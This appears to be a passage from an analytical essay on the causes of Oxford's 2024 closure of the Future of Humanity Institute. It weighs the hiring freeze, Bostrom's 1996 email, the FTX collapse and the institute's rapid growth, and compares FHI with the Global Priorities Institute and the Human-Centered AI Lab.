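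The press coverage contains little else from Oxford's side. The closest it comes to a Faculty comment is from an anonymous academic with links to the Faculty, who evidently sympathised with FHI and told Ough it was either amusing or terrifying that paperwork had killed a "research SAS team" (the SAS is a British special forces unit).

### Was the Faculty really short of capacity?

Sandberg partly agrees with the reason Oxford gave Bostrom. In explaining why so much of the 2018 grant went unspent, he puts "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring" first and the freeze second. So both sides accept that there were too few administrators for the work FHI created. They disagree about whether Oxford could have done something about it.

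The shortage was probably real. Sandberg believes that FHI's work with the reinsurer Amlin was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. A few years later the department received its largest gift ever, most of it meant for hiring people quickly. Few philosophy faculties would have had an administrative office prepared for this kind of work.

But FHI had money, and could have paid for more administrators if the freeze had not stopped it from hiring them. A full-time replacement for Tanya Singh in 2022 would have been an obvious way to reduce the Faculty's workload. Sandberg and Bostrom can reasonably reply that Oxford helped create the shortage it later gave as its reason for the closure.

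FHI's own administrators could not have done everything, though, because somebody in the Faculty still had to approve contracts and answer for the money. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the battles FHI picked, FHI made that person's job harder than necessary.

The timing of the closure also fits poorly with Oxford's explanation. FHI was at its largest just before the freeze and was much smaller by 2024, so it should have become less of a burden. Oxford could answer that a small institute without its own operations staff may need more help per head than a large one with a good team. That is plausible, but Oxford hasn't made the argument in public, and outsiders can't check it without figures for the Faculty's workload.

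A bigger difficulty is that a shortage of administrators in one faculty doesn't explain why the whole university had to give FHI up. FHI's senior staff had discussed joining a college and were talking to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. A larger department might easily have handled the administration. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but the physicists may have looked at the workload and declined. Oxford as a whole may also have lost interest in keeping FHI, in which case "bandwidth" was a polite way of saying the institute was no longer worth the trouble.

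### The 1996 email

Much of the press coverage discussed FHI's scandals alongside the closure. *Cherwell* took its headline from Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential threats and has called FHI's ideas "eugenics on steroids". Torres used to support longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, but now criticizes it. According to Ough, the *Guardian* focused its headline on Elon Musk, who had given £1 million for AI research in 2015, and then recounted the scandals of effective altruism.

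FHI's trouble with Oxford began before the worst of these scandals. In a 2019 document, staff listed administrative obstruction among the threats to the institute, more than three years before anyone outside was discussing the email. Staff could vote each other's suggestions up or down. The FHI veteran who described the document to Ough recalled that the most popular suggestion got 15 votes, and that a complaint about too much research ending up in private documents got 10. He gave no score for the administrative entries, so staff may not have ranked that worry highly. Even though staff had listed the danger, people don't seem to have expected the freeze, which came as a shock.

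Bostrom was 23 when he sent the email to a mailing list for transhumanists. During a conversation about offensive ways of putting things, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He also used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear the claim. Torres found the email in the list's archive years later. When Bostrom learned that it was about to be published, he released it himself on 9 January 2023 with an apology in which he "completely" repudiated it.

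The apology caused a second row. In it, Bostrom attributed some differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, but said that whether genes also contributed was outside his expertise. Some of his staff disapproved of it, and one FHI alumnus told Ough it was "insensitive". The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. In August 2023 a representative told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

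The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email cannot have caused it. But the email could have affected the non-renewal, which came only a few months after the investigation ended. Torres has claimed, second-hand, that the email was the "last straw". The claim fits the dates and is consistent with Sandberg's account, since the phrase implies there were earlier problems. But Torres is a hostile source who found the email, and a second-hand remark is hard to weigh without knowing who made it and whether that person had any part in the decision.

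The evidence that the email played no part in the closure isn't much better. Bostrom told Ough that he asked the university whether the two were connected, and that it said no. Bostrom would prefer that answer, and the university, having just cleared him over the email, would have found it awkward to tell him that it was closing his institute for the same reason. The finding is better evidence than the denial, because Oxford could have used the investigation to punish Bostrom if it had wanted to, and it found in his favour.

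The email may have harmed FHI more through Bostrom's suspension than through anyone's opinion of him. He was forbidden to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. His staff wanted to know where the institute stood, but people told Ough that the university refused to discuss it with them because this was a matter for the director. If the suspension started soon after the apology, FHI lost around seven months in which it might have negotiated over the freeze or arranged a move. On this view, the email could have helped to end FHI even if the people who made the decision never considered it.

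### FTX and effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 (Ough puts it in October). Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and FHI was close to the movement. In 2021 it had moved into Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. During the summer of 2022, people from the building, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give away large sums to protect the long-run future. Lewis Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

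As with the email, the dates rule out FTX's collapse as a cause of the freeze. FHI had lost many of its staff before the exchange failed. The collapse might have made the university less willing to rescue an institute so close to the movement. It may also have removed a possible source of money for setting up FHI outside Oxford, though Ough doesn't report that Bankman-Fried had offered any.

Ough imagines the philosophers' "disgruntlement" at the news but quotes none of them. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told him that the university had a "weird beef" with the movement, and blamed this on personal grudges. This is an outsider's guess about motives, and it fits badly with the Faculty's treatment of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which outlived FHI by more than a year. GPI employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and, according to Cherwell,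 a friend of Bankman-Fried, so it would have been an obvious place to start if Oxford had been cutting its ties with the movement because of FTX.

### What philosophers thought, and too many junior staff

Ough spoke to a don from another department whose impression was that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. This is one person's view of what others thought, but it isn't surprising. Sandberg recalls that many of the institute's topics once met with "sneers of derision", and FHI's staff came to feel less pressure to publish in the journals that the Faculty prized.

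Not every outsider shared this low opinion. Seth Baum, who works at another think tank on catastrophic risk, told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their fame with "significant research". The quality of the work also can't explain the date of the freeze. FHI had been studying strange subjects in the same Faculty since 2005, and it produced 40 journal articles in its first two years, when it was still writing papers to satisfy funders and appointment panels. Nobody has said when philosophers' opinion of its work fell, if it did.

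Low regard may explain why so few people at Oxford defended FHI. An overworked office has to decide whose forms to process first, and a head of department with limited time has to decide whose problems are worth solving. Professors who admired FHI might have argued that it deserved the effort, but Ough names no senior philosopher outside the institute who did.

The explanation that best fits the dates, the institute's attempts to grow, has the worst source, which is gossip. On the day of the closure, a reader of *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* asked whether the 1996 email had caused it. Another commenter didn't believe so, and had heard that the closure was largely "downstream of attempts to scale the institute" through the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, which meant hiring many junior people, something the university dislikes. The commenter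 also blamed Oxford's bureaucracy in general, citing an order to remove some plants because the university couldn't commit to watering them.

This is a rumour, and someone replied that it seemed misleading or at best a small part of the story, without saying what the rest was. The timing is consistent with it, though. The AI governance team started in 2017 and the scholars programme in 2018, staff numbers peaked just before the pandemic, and the freeze followed in 2020. With a programme of two-year posts, an administrative office also has to keep starting and ending contracts, whatever anyone thinks of the research. The rumour fits well with what Oxford told Bostrom about bandwidth, and with Sandberg's remark that FHI "grew too big for its hole". It doesn't explain why the university imposed a complete freeze instead of limiting staff numbers.

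At FHI's wake, Ord called its closure "overdetermined". Philosophers use the word for an event with more than one sufficient cause, so taken strictly, it implies that FHI would have closed even if one of its problems had gone away. Ord may have been speaking loosely, and Ough doesn't say which causes Ord had in mind. The freeze might have been sufficient by itself, since an institute on short contracts can't survive for long without hiring.

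It is harder to say the same of the causes of the freeze. Rapid growth, an overstretched office, and philosophers who didn't much care for FHI may have been enough to cause it only in combination. In that case, fixing one of them, for instance by growing more slowly or making more friends in the Faculty, might have saved the institute.

### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI is the closest thing to a control case. It belonged to the same Faculty and studied how to do the most good, including by protecting the long-run future. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It later shared Trajan House with FHI. In both his texts, Ough points out that GPI survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and calls it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible".

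That comparison is now out of date. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) says on its website that it closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI, but gives no reason. The proofs of Ough's chapter are dated June 2025, so GPI was still open when he finished it.

GPI's closure makes it a much weaker example of how to get on with Oxford. It lasted seven and a half years in the Faculty, while FHI lasted nearly 19. Critics of FHI can no longer cite GPI as proof that a more conventional institute would have been safe. Without a stated reason for GPI's closure, FHI's supporters can't blame the Faculty for it, since the money may have run out or its leaders may have moved on.

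The comparison is still useful for 2020 to 2024, when the Faculty housed both institutes. GPI was then working on existential risk, artificial intelligence and the moral standing of digital minds, all of which were FHI subjects. It took money from the same foundation as FHI and had at least as close a connection to effective altruism. The Faculty evidently tolerated these things in GPI, so an explanation of why it treated FHI differently has to rest on something GPI didn't share.

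Several differences between GPI and FHI could be the explanation. GPI had far less money to process, since FHI's 2018 award alone was worth more than three times GPI's founding funds. GPI concentrated on philosophy, economics and psychology, whereas FHI also wanted biologists and computer scientists. GPI published many papers in leading philosophy journals that any member of the Faculty would recognise, such as *Noûs* and *Ethics*. Different people also ran it. All these differences could have helped GPI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of FHI's size from that of its reputation or its director. Ough also doesn't say whether the Faculty ever froze GPI's hiring, which would be the most useful thing to know.

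### The Human-Centered AI Lab

Ough writes that Oxford announced a new AI lab in the Faculty of Philosophy within four months of closing FHI. In its announcement, *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, the university promised a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough thinks the new lab sounded much like FHI with different staff and more respect for classical philosophy, and assumes that Oxford designed it as a replacement.

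If Ough is right, Oxford's talk of bandwidth looks like an excuse, because the Faculty found room for a new lab almost as soon as it had closed the institute. But he offers no evidence for this beyond the timing and the language. The lab's director, Philipp Koralus, was already a member of the philosophy faculty, and its money came from the Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, as Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported. A new donor interested in philosophy is enough to explain the lab's timing.

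HAI Lab has also turned out to be different from FHI. It describes its aim as a "philosophy-to-code pipeline", meaning that philosophers and programmers work together to turn ideas about reason and agency into open-source software. One project is a software package based on a theory of human reasoning, and another tests whether language models make the same logical mistakes as people. None of its listed projects is about engineered pandemics or human extinction.

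The lab is probably much easier to administer, too. Its website lists 15 people, including a Google DeepMind engineer, a director at Nvidia and several doctoral students. It advertises positions as "unfunded by HAI Lab and unpaid". Eight of the 15 are Cosmos Fellows, so some may have money from the donor, but that is very different from putting 40 people on Oxford contracts. A faculty could really have had the capacity for this lab but not for FHI.

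The lab was still active in 2026, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave its second annual lecture. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026) lists Koralus as director of the lab "at the Institute for Ethics in AI", another Oxford research centre. In 2024, a LessWrong commenter said the institute's scope seemed to overlap somewhat with FHI's.
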